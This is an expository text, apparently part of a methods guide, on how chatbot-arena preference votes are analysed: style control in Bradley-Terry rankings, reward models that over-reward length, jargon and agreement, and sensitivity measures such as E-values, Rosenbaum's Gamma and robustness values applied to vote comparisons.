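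When the format might reasonably be part of the claim, a study can use two formats and report both results. It should draw annotators for both at random from the same pool, have them judge the same answers, and repeat part of each format with new annotators. The repeats would show how much annotators disagree when the format stays the same, which the 2023 study couldn't separate from the effect of changing it. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating questions to the same person and varying the wording. In data they examined, excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But inconsistent annotators may also hold different views, so excluding them can change whose preferences the data represent.

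## Whether style is a bias or part of the answer

A website controls how fast a stored answer appears, but the model determines how long the answer is and how many headings it has. Length and formatting are therefore usually mediators, features of the answer through which the model influences the vote. If annotators like long answers and model A writes longer ones than model B, A wins votes because of how it writes. Length could still confound the comparison if, for example, a site cut A's answers off at 300 words but left B's whole, because length would then depend partly on the site.

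Many papers nevertheless call style a confounder. *Does style matter?*, published in 2024 by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, uses the word for length but notes that its definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *MedArena* (2026), about an arena for clinicians, applies it to length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. The word fits better when the question is about content. If someone asks whether accurate answers win more votes, the exposure is accuracy, and length can confound the result if accurate answers are also longer. In a ranking, the exposure is instead the model that wrote the answer.

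Adjusting for a mediator answers a different question. Write A(z) for A's answer in style z, and z_A and z_B for the styles the two models normally use. A raw win rate estimates

$$P[A(z_A) \text{ beats } B(z_B)]$$

while an adjusted one aims at

$$P[A(z) \text{ beats } B(z)]$$

which is how the models would compare with equal presentation. Someone choosing between two chatbots as they come needs the raw figure. Someone who plans to reformat every answer anyway may prefer the adjusted one.

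### Style control

LMSYS added style to the Bradley-Terry model in August 2024 and called the method "style control". The log-odds of a win become

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1-P(A \text{ beats } B)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

Here z_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, and γ_f is the weight of that feature, estimated from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. The original features were length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. It then put the features on a common scale.

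Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on this relative measure, had 1.28 times the odds of winning. That advantage equals about 43 Elo points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text ranking in November 2026. The weight may have changed since 2024, though LMArena (2025) found its style weights fairly stable over time. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimated the weight of length at 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of its own voting, both with wide intervals that include the 2024 figure.

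In an invented example, B is slightly better at equal length (s_A − s_B = −0.1), but A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. With the 2024 weight, A's log-odds of winning are −0.1 + 0.249 = 0.149. A therefore wins 53.7% of the actual votes but would win 47.5% at equal length, and both figures can be correct.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. A lead in that view therefore predicts the win rate only between answers that don't differ in the measured style, and the raw win rate may be higher or lower. In August 2025, however, Arena made the formula without style control the default for models that search the web, because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them first.

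### What adjustment did to the French ranking

The most detailed test of style control so far uses votes from Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues took 137,113 decisive French-language votes on 116 models and reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted, leaving out anything the model wrote later. They fitted a score for every model along with five formatting features. They then added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure in a joint model, which used the 127,092 votes with all the measurements. The table gives the percentage increase in the odds of winning for one standard deviation more of each feature than the rival answer had:

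| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Headers | 22.3 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Lists | 16.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Emoji | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Code blocks | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The apparent effect of bold text falls by more than half between the first column and the last. On the same 127,092 votes, the figure for bold fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the researchers added length and language, so the slightly smaller sample can't explain the drop. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of lists, so the estimate for any one feature depends on which others are in the model. In the joint model, length raised the odds by 8.3%, and varied vocabulary, measured in a way that hardly depends on length, raised them by 16.8%.

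The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public ranking also controls for style by default. In July 2026, turning that control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Anyone who already expected GPT-5.3 to lead may see these moves as corrections, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with these benchmarks better than the raw ranking does. The researchers found no sign of this. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks,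 but chance could explain each difference. The comparison is also weak because the broadest benchmark had no matching results for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, and because tests of mathematics or coding may miss qualities that users reasonably want, such as clarity.

### The case for adjusting

Treating the adjusted ranking as the better measure of quality assumes that style is irrelevant to quality, that the analyst has measured every aspect of style, and that the formula describes its effect correctly.

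A developer can add bold text to every answer without making the model any more accurate, and if votes reward this, an arena encourages it. That is one reason to treat style as a bias, but a longer answer may win because it is more complete. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers at different levels of quality, and the longer answer was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. Equalising length in such data would remove nearly all the difference in quality along with any bias. The researchers tried to separate length from quality by generating new answers with the lengths reversed and collecting 300 further judgements from 12 returning annotators. They concluded that even this didn't distinguish a bias towards length from a response to quality.

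Formatting can also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember more from teaching materials. Choosing between two chatbot answers isn't the same as studying, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that bold text only distracts.

The premise of complete measurement fails more plainly, because nobody has an agreed list of what counts as style. The ranks below come from LMSYS's analysis of August 2024:

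| Model | Raw | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting. When Arena also controlled for emoji and emotional tone in April 2025, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the drier Claude 3.7 rose. Controlling only for length and formatting had left the advantage of a cheerful tone in the scores.

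Controlling for more style features isn't necessarily better, since some of them may be part of doing what the user asked. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes. Arena attributes this to users sometimes asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, controlling for tone would penalise a model for following the instruction.

The formula assumes that a feature has the same effect on the log-odds in every comparison. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Code blocks helped on coding prompts and hurt on writing prompts, which may be why they appear to have almost no effect overall. In the joint model, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when the user had written a single message and by 3.1% in longer conversations. An analyst can add terms for such differences,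 as the researchers did for topic and conversation length.

### How adjustment can create a bias

Extra terms don't help when an unmeasured cause affects both style and the vote. Suppose, hypothetically, that A and B are equally good. Each gives a complete answer half the time, independently of the other. Annotators ignore length, choose the complete answer in 80% of cases when only one is complete, and otherwise split evenly. A is simply wordier, writing 400 words when its answer is complete and 300 when it isn't, while B writes 300 and 200. Four cases are equally likely:

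| A's answer | B's answer | A's extra words | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 400 words | Incomplete, 200 words | 200 | 80% |
| Complete, 400 words | Complete, 300 words | 100 | 50% |
| Incomplete, 300 words | Incomplete, 200 words | 100 | 50% |
| Incomplete, 300 words | Complete, 300 words | 0 | 20% |

A wins 50% of the votes overall, which is the right result. Now let an analyst who hasn't recorded completeness control for length, using the plain difference in hundreds of words. The style-control formula fits these numbers perfectly:

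$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1-P(A \text{ beats } B)} = -1.39 + 1.39 \times \frac{\text{extra words}}{100}$$

Adjusting for length puts A behind B by 1.39 in log-odds, or about 241 Elo points, even though the models are equally good and length didn't influence any vote. This happens because when the two answers are equally long, A's is always incomplete and B's is always complete, so the adjustment compares A's worst answers with B's best.

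The fit gives each model its own score, so it estimates the effect of length from cases where the gap in length differs from the usual gap for that pair of models. In the example, those are the cases where only one answer is complete. The formula then applies the same effect to A's constant wordiness, which is unrelated to completeness. LMSYS warned of this kind of problem in 2024, giving the example that writing out its reasoning may make a model's answer both longer and better.

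Randomly assigning the models doesn't solve this, because style is not randomly assigned. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on how people work with AI that had the same problem. On one task, an intervention lowered document quality scores by 4.96 points, and the analysis attributed about a third of the drop to word count. That estimate is valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both word count and quality, which the paper calls a strong assumption that may fail.

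A better method is to set the style directly. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) abandoned a statistical adjustment for length because it removed too much. It instead asked the model for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and grouped the results by requested rather than actual length. An arena could similarly show the same words with or without bold text, chosen at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of style, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment two years later. Randomising bold text would show whether it changes votes, but not whether that change is a bias, since people might prefer the bold version because it is easier to use.

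### How reward models amplify style

The distinction between what people like and what merely accompanies it also matters when a reward model is trained on votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models rely more than people do on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to contain more of it. GPT-4o then rewrote each new version to undo the change, so that both answers in a pair had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

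Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so people on average slightly disliked what the reward model rewarded. Four reward models and three AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

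A small imbalance in the training data may be the cause. In 2,500 examples from the collection used to train all four reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. This weak tendency may reflect something else about those answers, such as expertise. A reward model can still learn to treat jargon as a general sign of quality, much as Loghmani's model picked up "Monday" from a slight imbalance in forum scores. Because the four models shared this training data, their results are not four independent confirmations.

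List formatting was an exception. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time in the training data. In the rewritten pairs, people and reward models both strongly preferred structure, and they disagreed in only about 15% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the surface feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Penalising a feature that people wanted made the reward models worse at predicting their choices. Style control can likewise remove part of what makes an answer good.

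The amplification may also shrink as reward models improve. *WorldPM* (2025) suggests that preference models gradually lose their bias towards length as training scale increases. In the meantime, a developer who trains on a reward model's scores may get a chatbot that uses more jargon than its users want.

### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas publish the raw ranking beside adjusted ones, state what each adjustment removes, and treat the difference as a sensitivity analysis. Arena already publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. If one model leads another in both versions, the measured style features don't decide the comparison. If the order changes, as it did for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which model is better depends on whether presentation counts.

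Under the proposal, arenas would also specify the adjustments in advance. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus could have ranked 8th, 10th, 14th or 16th depending on which features LMSYS controlled for, so someone choosing the features after seeing the results could have picked any of those four ranks.

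## The Cornfield condition and the E-value

An arena can publish its ranking with and without style control because it has the text of every answer, but it can't adjust for a factor nobody recorded, such as annotators' leniency. An analyst can still calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to account for a difference between two models. Epidemiologists developed this method during the dispute over smoking.

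### Fisher's hidden trait

By the late 1950s, studies had put smokers' risk of lung cancer at about nine times that of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. According to Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (2010), Fisher couldn't name the trait but believed it was genetic. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered him in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) without identifying the trait. If smoking were harmless, the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found or suggested a trait like that.

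The proof works for votes too. In the running example, two teams tested models A and B separately against the same reference model. A won 72% of its votes and B won 53%, a ratio of 1.36. Suppose that A and B are in fact equally good and that one yes-or-no trait of the annotators causes the whole difference. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of annotators with the trait in the two studies, with p_A the larger. Let w₁ be the win rate among annotators with the trait and w₀ the lower win rate among the rest. The observed ratio is then

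$$RR = \frac{p_A w_1 + (1-p_A)w_0}{p_B w_1 + (1-p_B)w_0}$$

Multiplying out and dividing by p_B w₁ gives

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = RR + \frac{w_0}{w_1 p_B}\left[(1-p_B)RR - (1-p_A)\right]$$

The bracket is positive because RR is greater than 1 and 1 − p_B is greater than 1 − p_A. So p_A/p_B must exceed RR, which is the Cornfield condition. The trait must be more than 1.36 times as common among A's annotators as among B's.

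A second condition is that the trait's effect on the votes, w₁/w₀, must be at least as large as RR, because A's win rate can't be higher than w₁ and B's can't be lower than w₀. Poole points out that the 1959 paper proves only the first condition and that others added the second, though later writers often credit the paper with both.

Ninefold differences are rare in preference data. It is easier to think of confounders that could explain a small ratio, but that doesn't mean one of them does, as the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke warned in a commentary quoted by the statistician Milo Schield.

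### The bias factor

A trait can meet both conditions and still be too weak. If it is 1.4 times as common among A's annotators and raises the win rate by a factor of 1.4, it can't produce a ratio of 1.36, because its two effects only partly add up. The bias factor combines them. Write R_M for the trait's ratio with the model, p_A/p_B, and R_V for its ratio with the vote, w₁/w₀. Replacing p_B by p_A/R_M in the first formula gives

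$$RR = \frac{1+p_A(R_V-1)}{1+p_A(R_V-1)/R_M}$$

This grows as p_A grows, so the worst case is p_A = 1, where all of A's annotators have the trait. The ratio is then

$$BF = \frac{R_M R_V}{R_M+R_V-1}$$

For the trait with two ratios of 1.4, the bias factor is 1.96/1.8, or 1.09. Ding and VanderWeele proved in 2016 that the same bound holds for factors with any number of categories, and for several factors at once. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur give the general definitions in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (2019). To find R_V, an analyst divides the highest win rate in any category by the lowest, separately for each model, and takes the larger result. R_M is the largest ratio, across categories, of a category's share in A's study to its share in B's.

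Dividing the observed ratio by the bias factor gives the lowest possible true ratio. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) apply this to a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants. The study did not record whether the mothers smoked. If smoking raised the risk of death fourfold and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, the bias factor would be 4 × 2/(4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. The true ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6, or 2.4.

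Leniency in the running example has the same two strengths. Lenient annotators made up 80% of A's study and 20% of B's, so R_M is 4. They gave A a win in 80% of votes, compared with 40% among strict annotators, so R_V is 2 (for B the ratio is slightly lower, 85/45). The bias factor is again 1.6, but here dividing the observed ratio of 1.36 by it gives 0.85, which puts B ahead. The true ratio with equal mixes of annotators is 60/65, or 0.92. The bound is lower than this because it assumes the worst possible distribution of the trait, while a fifth of A's annotators were strict.

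### One number for both strengths

An analyst who doesn't know R_M and R_V can instead ask how large both would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding call this the E-value. To find it, set both ratios equal to E and the bias factor equal to the observed ratio:

$$RR = \frac{E^2}{2E-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E^2 - 2RR\,E + RR = 0$$

The equation has two solutions. One is below 1, which R_M and R_V can't be, and the other is

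$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

For the running example,

$$E = 1.36 + \sqrt{1.36 \times 0.36} \approx 2.06$$

A hidden trait could therefore explain away A's lead if it were 2.06 times as common among A's annotators as among B's and multiplied the win rate by 2.06. In the worst case, all of A's annotators and 49% of B's would have the trait, and either model would win 72% of votes from annotators with the trait and 35% from the rest. A would then win 72% and B 53%, as observed, even though the models were equally good.

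A confounder just strong enough to explain away a lead leaves the models tied. To find the strength needed to reach some other true ratio, an analyst divides the observed ratio by that target before applying the E-value formula. If the true ratio is 0.95, with B slightly ahead, the adjusted ratio is 1.36/0.95, or 1.43, and the E-value is about 2.21. A reversal therefore always requires a stronger confounder than a tie, though the difference here is small.

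Leniency reversed the comparison even though its ratio with the vote, 2, is below both 2.06 and 2.21. It could do so because its ratio with the model was 4. The E-value is the point where the two strengths are equal, and a factor that is weaker on one side can make up for it on the other:

| Ratio with the model | Ratio with the vote needed for a tie | Ratio with the vote needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
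| 1.5 | 4.80 | 10.21 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.50 |

An analyst who knows roughly how much the two groups of annotators differed can get a more useful answer from such a table than from the E-value alone.

### Recorded factors and chance

When a study has adjusted for some factors, both ratios refer to what the hidden factor adds beyond them. Suppose both teams had recorded which annotators edit text for a living, and that editors tend to be strict. Among the non-editors, say, 90% of A's annotators are lenient and 60% of B's. A then wins 76% of the non-editors' votes and B wins 69%, a ratio of 1.10 with an E-value of 1.44. That E-value is lower than 2.06, but leniency is also a weaker confounder among non-editors, because it is only 1.5 times as common on A's side. Its bias factor falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Dividing 1.10 by 1.2 gives 0.92, so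 leniency is still enough to put B ahead.

The same E-value can therefore mean different things in different studies. VanderWeele and Ding imagine two studies of breastfeeding that both have an E-value of 2.5. One study adjusted for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, while the other adjusted only for whether the mother had been to college. The first result is more robust, because a hidden factor would need that strength even after adjustment for five recorded factors instead of one. But adjustment doesn't always help, as the earlier example of the quality badge showed.

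An E-value calculated from the observed ratio does not account for chance. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating one for the end of the 95% confidence interval closer to 1. In the running example, the interval is about 1.27 to 1.46 if the votes are independent, and the E-value for the lower limit is about 1.85. With the same win rates but only 100 votes per study, the lower limit would be 1.09 and its E-value 1.40. If the interval includes 1, the E-value for the limit is set to 1, because chance alone could account for the lead.

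More votes raise the E-value for the limit towards 2.06 but never past it. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, if both of the confounder's true ratios are below this E-value, the corrected result will point the same way as the observed one at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

### Factors that are the same for both answers

These calculations apply to models that different people judged. In a blind comparison, where one annotator reads both answers, the formula gives a bias factor of exactly 1 for any of that annotator's traits. Count each answer as a separate record. Every record for A has a matching record for B from the same person, so lenient annotators make up exactly the same share of both. R_M is therefore 1, and

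$$BF = \frac{1 \times R_V}{1+R_V-1} = 1$$

This holds however large R_V is. It also holds for anything else that is the same for both answers, such as the prompt's topic. Random assignment to two separate studies would make R_M close to 1, while judging both answers makes it exactly 1.

Only variables that differ within a pair can have a larger bias factor. Examples are the side of the screen, whether the site replays a stored answer or cuts one short, and whether an answer comes from the same company as the previous turn in the chat. Length and headings also differ within a pair, but they are usually mediators, so entering them in the formula would count part of the model's own effect as bias.

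In the earlier example, A appeared on the left in 70% of battles and B in 30%, so the ratio relating side to model is 70/30, or 2.33. A won 66.8% of votes on the left and 28.9% on the right, a ratio of 2.31. Together, these ratios give a bias factor of 1.48. A's observed lead of 55.4% to 44.6% is a ratio of 1.24, and correction could lower it to as little as 1.24/1.48, or 0.84. Balancing the sides would make the bias factor 1.

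Other factors fit this method less well. When a site replays A's stored answer, A becomes less likely to win and B more likely, so the factor has to describe both answers. Methods built for matched pairs handle this better.

### The dispute over automatic use

Epidemiologists adopted the E-value quickly. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that had reported 516 E-values by the end of 2018. The median E-value was 1.82 where a paper's authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so their judgments evidently depended little on the size of the E-value. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific variable that might have confounded the results.

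Critics object that this use is automatic. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) collects several of their arguments. Greenland complained that the E-value merely restates the observed ratio and uses no information about which confounders exist or how common they are. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that a large E-value isn't very reassuring when dozens of modest confounders could have a large combined effect. Greenland also thought that a small E-value could cause needless alarm, because hidden factors often overlap with those already controlled. MacLehose and colleagues, including Poole and Greenland, dismissed E-values for confounders that nobody suspects as "unwarranted paranoia", because discoveries of such confounders have rarely overturned plausible findings in epidemiology.

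The objections that E-values are too reassuring and that they are too alarming can both be right. Sjölander and Greenland showed how, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They studied whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis, and assumed for the exercise that 14 recorded factors were the only confounders. The observed ratio was 1.24 before they controlled for any of these factors, compared with a true ratio of 1.15, so the bias was only 7%. But the 14 factors together had a ratio of 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with the diagnosis, because these ratios compare the most extreme combinations of age, illness, occupation and other factors, however few patients have them. This gave a lower bound of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is too low to be useful. After they controlled for the five most influential factors, the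 bias was below 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70.

A small example with votes shows the same thing. Suppose four independent traits are each present in 52% of A's annotators and 40% of B's, and each multiplies the chance of a win by 1.2. Each trait alone has a bias factor of 1.04. Having all four is 2.86 times as common among A's annotators as among B's, and the chance of a win is 2.07 times as high with all four as with none. The joint bias factor is therefore 1.51, enough to reverse a ratio of 1.36, but the actual bias is only 1.09, which would leave A well ahead.

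VanderWeele and colleagues reply that an analyst needn't consider the extremes if adjusting for a coarser version of the confounder removes nearly all the bias. In their example, a confounder with unlimited values has an infinite ratio with the exposure and a ratio of 55.6 with the outcome. Sorting its values into five groups lowers the ratios to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for those groups leaves a bias of less than 1%. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this works in theory but doubt that researchers can guess the ratios for groupings of a variable they haven't measured.

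In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) largely accept the complaint that E-values are misused. They set no threshold for a large E-value. They ask researchers to report an E-value for the confidence limit, name the confounders they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the measured strength of similar factors. They also point out that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding, so the usual alternative to a crude calculation was no discussion at all. Both sides accept the E-value as a quick check for a single known factor that the study didn't record.

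### Which objections carry over to votes

The complaint about automatic use also applies to preference data. Anyone can turn a ranking into a column of E-values in a few minutes without considering what the hidden factor might be. Software already calculates E-values, and Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) found in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* that three of four language models exactly reproduced all 11 E-values from four published studies. But judging whether a confounder as strong as the E-value is plausible takes evidence about real annotators and interfaces.

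Many modest confounders are a serious problem when different people rated the two models, because those people may differ in age, expertise, nationality and much else. The problem is much smaller for direct blind votes, where all those traits have a ratio of 1 with the model and the website can record most of the remaining factors. MacLehose and colleagues' reassurance about unsuspected confounders is weaker here than in medicine, because researchers have studied preference votes for only a few years. Few people would have guessed, for instance, that replaying a stored answer instantly would make it less likely to win.

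Dependence on scale is a bigger problem for votes than for disease. Deaths from lung cancer are rare, so epidemiologists naturally count deaths rather than survivals, but an analyst of votes could just as naturally count losses as wins. In the running example, B loses 47% of its votes and A loses 28%, so counting losses gives a ratio of 1.68 and an E-value of 2.75, compared with 2.06 for wins. The higher E-value doesn't make the result more robust, since leniency's ratio with the outcome also rises, from 2 to 3.67, because B loses 55% of strict annotators' votes and only 15% of lenient annotators'. Analysts therefore have to compare an E-value with a factor's effect on the same outcome, wins or losses.

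For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest replacing RR with the square root of the odds ratio, a compromise that treats wins and losses alike. The approximation works well when win rates lie between 20% and 80%. In the running example the odds ratio is 2.28, its square root is 1.51, and the E-value is 2.39. The method suits Bradley-Terry scores, which are log-odds. If two models tested separately against the same reference differ by 100 Elo points, the square root of their odds ratio is 1.33 and the E-value is 2. *Website and R Package for Computing E-Values* (Mathur, Ding and colleagues, 2018) uses the same ratio, 1.33, to explain what an E-value of 2 means: a yes-or-no confounder would have to double the risk and be twice as common in one group.

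Poole argues that differences are often more informative than ratios when the outcome is common. If a yes-or-no trait causes the whole difference between two win rates, then

$$\text{difference in win rates} = (p_A-p_B)(w_1-w_0)$$

Neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the observed difference. To explain A's 19-point lead, a trait would have to be at least 19 points more common among A's annotators and raise the win rate by at least 19 points. If the two differences were equal, each would have to be about 44 points. Leniency was 60 points more common in A's study and raised each model's win rate by 40 points, which gives a bias of 24 points. Subtracting B's real lead of 5 points leaves A's observed lead of 19 points.

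Differences are particularly useful for ruling out rare traits. Poole gives the example of a survey question about often feeling like smashing things, to which 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers said yes. The ratio of about 2.6 seemed large enough to explain smokers' higher rate of heart disease, but the gap of 1.2 percentage points was too small to account for the difference in deaths. A trait shared by 4% of A's annotators and 1% of B's has a ratio of 4, the same as leniency. If it also doubles the win rate, its bias factor is 1.6, but it can't shift the comparison by more than 3 percentage points.

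## Bounds for paired votes and for regression

The E-value works best when different people judged the two models. On an arena, one annotator usually reads both answers, so each vote is a matched pair. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a bound for such pairs that doesn't require separate estimates of how strongly a hidden factor is linked to the model and to the vote.

### Votes as matched pairs

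Rosenbaum designed the bound for studies that pair each treated patient with an untreated one who matches on every recorded factor. A hidden difference, such as a more serious illness, could still have made one of them more likely to get the treatment. Gamma (Γ) is the largest ratio the analyst allows between the two patients' odds of treatment. At Γ = 1, hidden factors make no difference, and both patients were equally likely to be treated. At Γ = 2, one patient could have had up to twice the other's odds.

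A decisive vote also has this structure, because exactly one of two answers wins. Suppose models A and B are equally good, in the sense that the same answer would win whichever model had written it. Without hidden bias, the winning answer is A's half the time. With hidden bias of at most Γ,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

As a worked illustration, let A win 560 of 1,000 decisive votes. If every vote were a coin toss, A would do this well less than once in 10,000 trials. The analyst now raises Γ until such a result would turn up 5% of the time, the usual one-sided threshold for significance. Writing p for A's chance of winning each vote, that happens when

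$$\frac{0.56-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/1000}} = 1.645 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.534, \quad \Gamma = \frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.15$$

A hidden factor that raised A's odds by 15% in every vote would therefore be enough to make the lead statistically insignificant.

Collecting more votes raises the threshold only slightly. At the same win rate, it is 1.23 with 10,000 votes and 1.26 with 100,000. It cannot exceed 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, because a confounder of that strength would produce the whole lead by itself.

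Rosenbaum calls this limit, 1.27 here, the design sensitivity. A researcher can raise it by choosing a sharper comparison, such as one that counts only strong preferences. If annotators had marked 400 of the 1,000 votes as "much better" and A had won 250 of those, the limit for those votes would be 1.67. The result would stay significant up to a Γ of about 1.41, despite the smaller sample. This assumes that the hidden factor shifts strong preferences no more than weak ones. Counting only strong votes also changes the question, as a tie button does, to how often A is much better. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists designing studies for robustness alongside measures like the E-value, which analysts calculate after the data are in.

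The bound is pessimistic because it lets the hidden factor favour A in every vote. In the caching experiment on Compar:IA, freshly written answers beat replayed ones in 78% of decisive votes, or odds of 3.5 to 1, far above 1.27. But if the models were equal and the site replayed only B's answers, replays would have to affect about 21% of battles to give A its 56%. Comparing Γ with a measured bias therefore requires knowing how often the bias occurs and which model it favours, as well as how strong it is when it occurs.

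### Impact times imbalance

Separate studies of A and B contain no pairs of this kind, and analysts usually compare such studies by regression. In the running example, A's annotators were mostly lenient and B's mostly strict. Let V be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, M be 1 for votes on A and 0 for votes on B, and Z be 1 for a lenient annotator and 0 for a strict one. The analyst would like to fit

$$V = \alpha + \tau M + \gamma Z + \text{error}$$

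where τ is the difference between the models among equally lenient annotators. Nobody recorded Z, so the analyst has to leave it out, and the estimate of τ absorbs part of its effect. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, sum it up as the hidden factor's "impact times its imbalance". For leniency these are 0.40 and 0.60, the same two differences whose product gave a bias of 24 points in the earlier calculation with win rates.

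Those two numbers are easy to interpret for a yes-or-no trait. They are harder to interpret for something like expertise, which has no natural unit, or for several factors at once. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in terms of partial R², the share of a variable's remaining variance that a factor explains once the analyst has accounted for the others:

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_{V\sim Z|M}\; R^2_{M\sim Z}}{1-R^2_{M\sim Z}}}\times\frac{\text{sd}(V \text{ given } M)}{\text{sd}(M)}$$

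Leniency explains 0.36 of the variance in which model an annotator judged and about 0.11 of the variance in votes that remains once the model is known. The two standard deviations are 0.475 and 0.5, and the formula again gives a bias of 0.24.

The robustness value reduces this to one number, much as the E-value does for ratios. It is the share of remaining variance that a confounder must explain in both the model indicator and the vote to bring the estimated difference to zero:

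$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right), \qquad f^2=\frac{R^2_{V\sim M}}{1-R^2_{V\sim M}}$$

In the running example, the model explains 3.85% of the variance in votes, so f² is 0.040 and the robustness value is about 0.18. A yes-or-no trait would reach 0.18 for both the model and the vote if 71% of A's annotators and 29% of B's had it and it raised the win rate by about 45 points. A factor below 0.18 for both can't remove A's lead. Leniency is above 0.18 for the model and below it for the vote, so the robustness value alone can't show whether leniency could remove the lead. The full formula gives a bias of 0.24, which is more than enough to remove the lead of 0.19.

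Allowing for chance lowers the figure. With 1,000 votes on each model, a confounder at 0.14 on both sides would be enough to make the lead insignificant at the two-sided 5% level. With a hundred times as many votes, that threshold would rise to nearly 0.18 and then level off, as Γ does.

A hidden factor can explain at most 100% of the variance in votes, but the formula's term for its link with the model grows without limit as that link approaches 1. Cinelli and Hazlett use this to define an extreme scenario, in which the hidden factor explains all the variance in votes that the model doesn't. Its required link with the model then equals the share of variance in votes that the model explains, which is 3.85% here. This would be a trait that settled every vote by itself and was present in 72% of A's annotators and 53% of B's.

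The extreme scenario helps an analyst who knows how annotators were assigned but can't guess what influences their votes. Suppose the teams had pooled their annotators, split them at random into two groups of 1,000, and still found a 19-point lead. The share of annotators with any given trait would usually differ by less than 5 points between the groups, so the trait would explain under 0.3% of the variance in the model indicator. Even a trait that decided every vote would then fall well short of erasing the lead.

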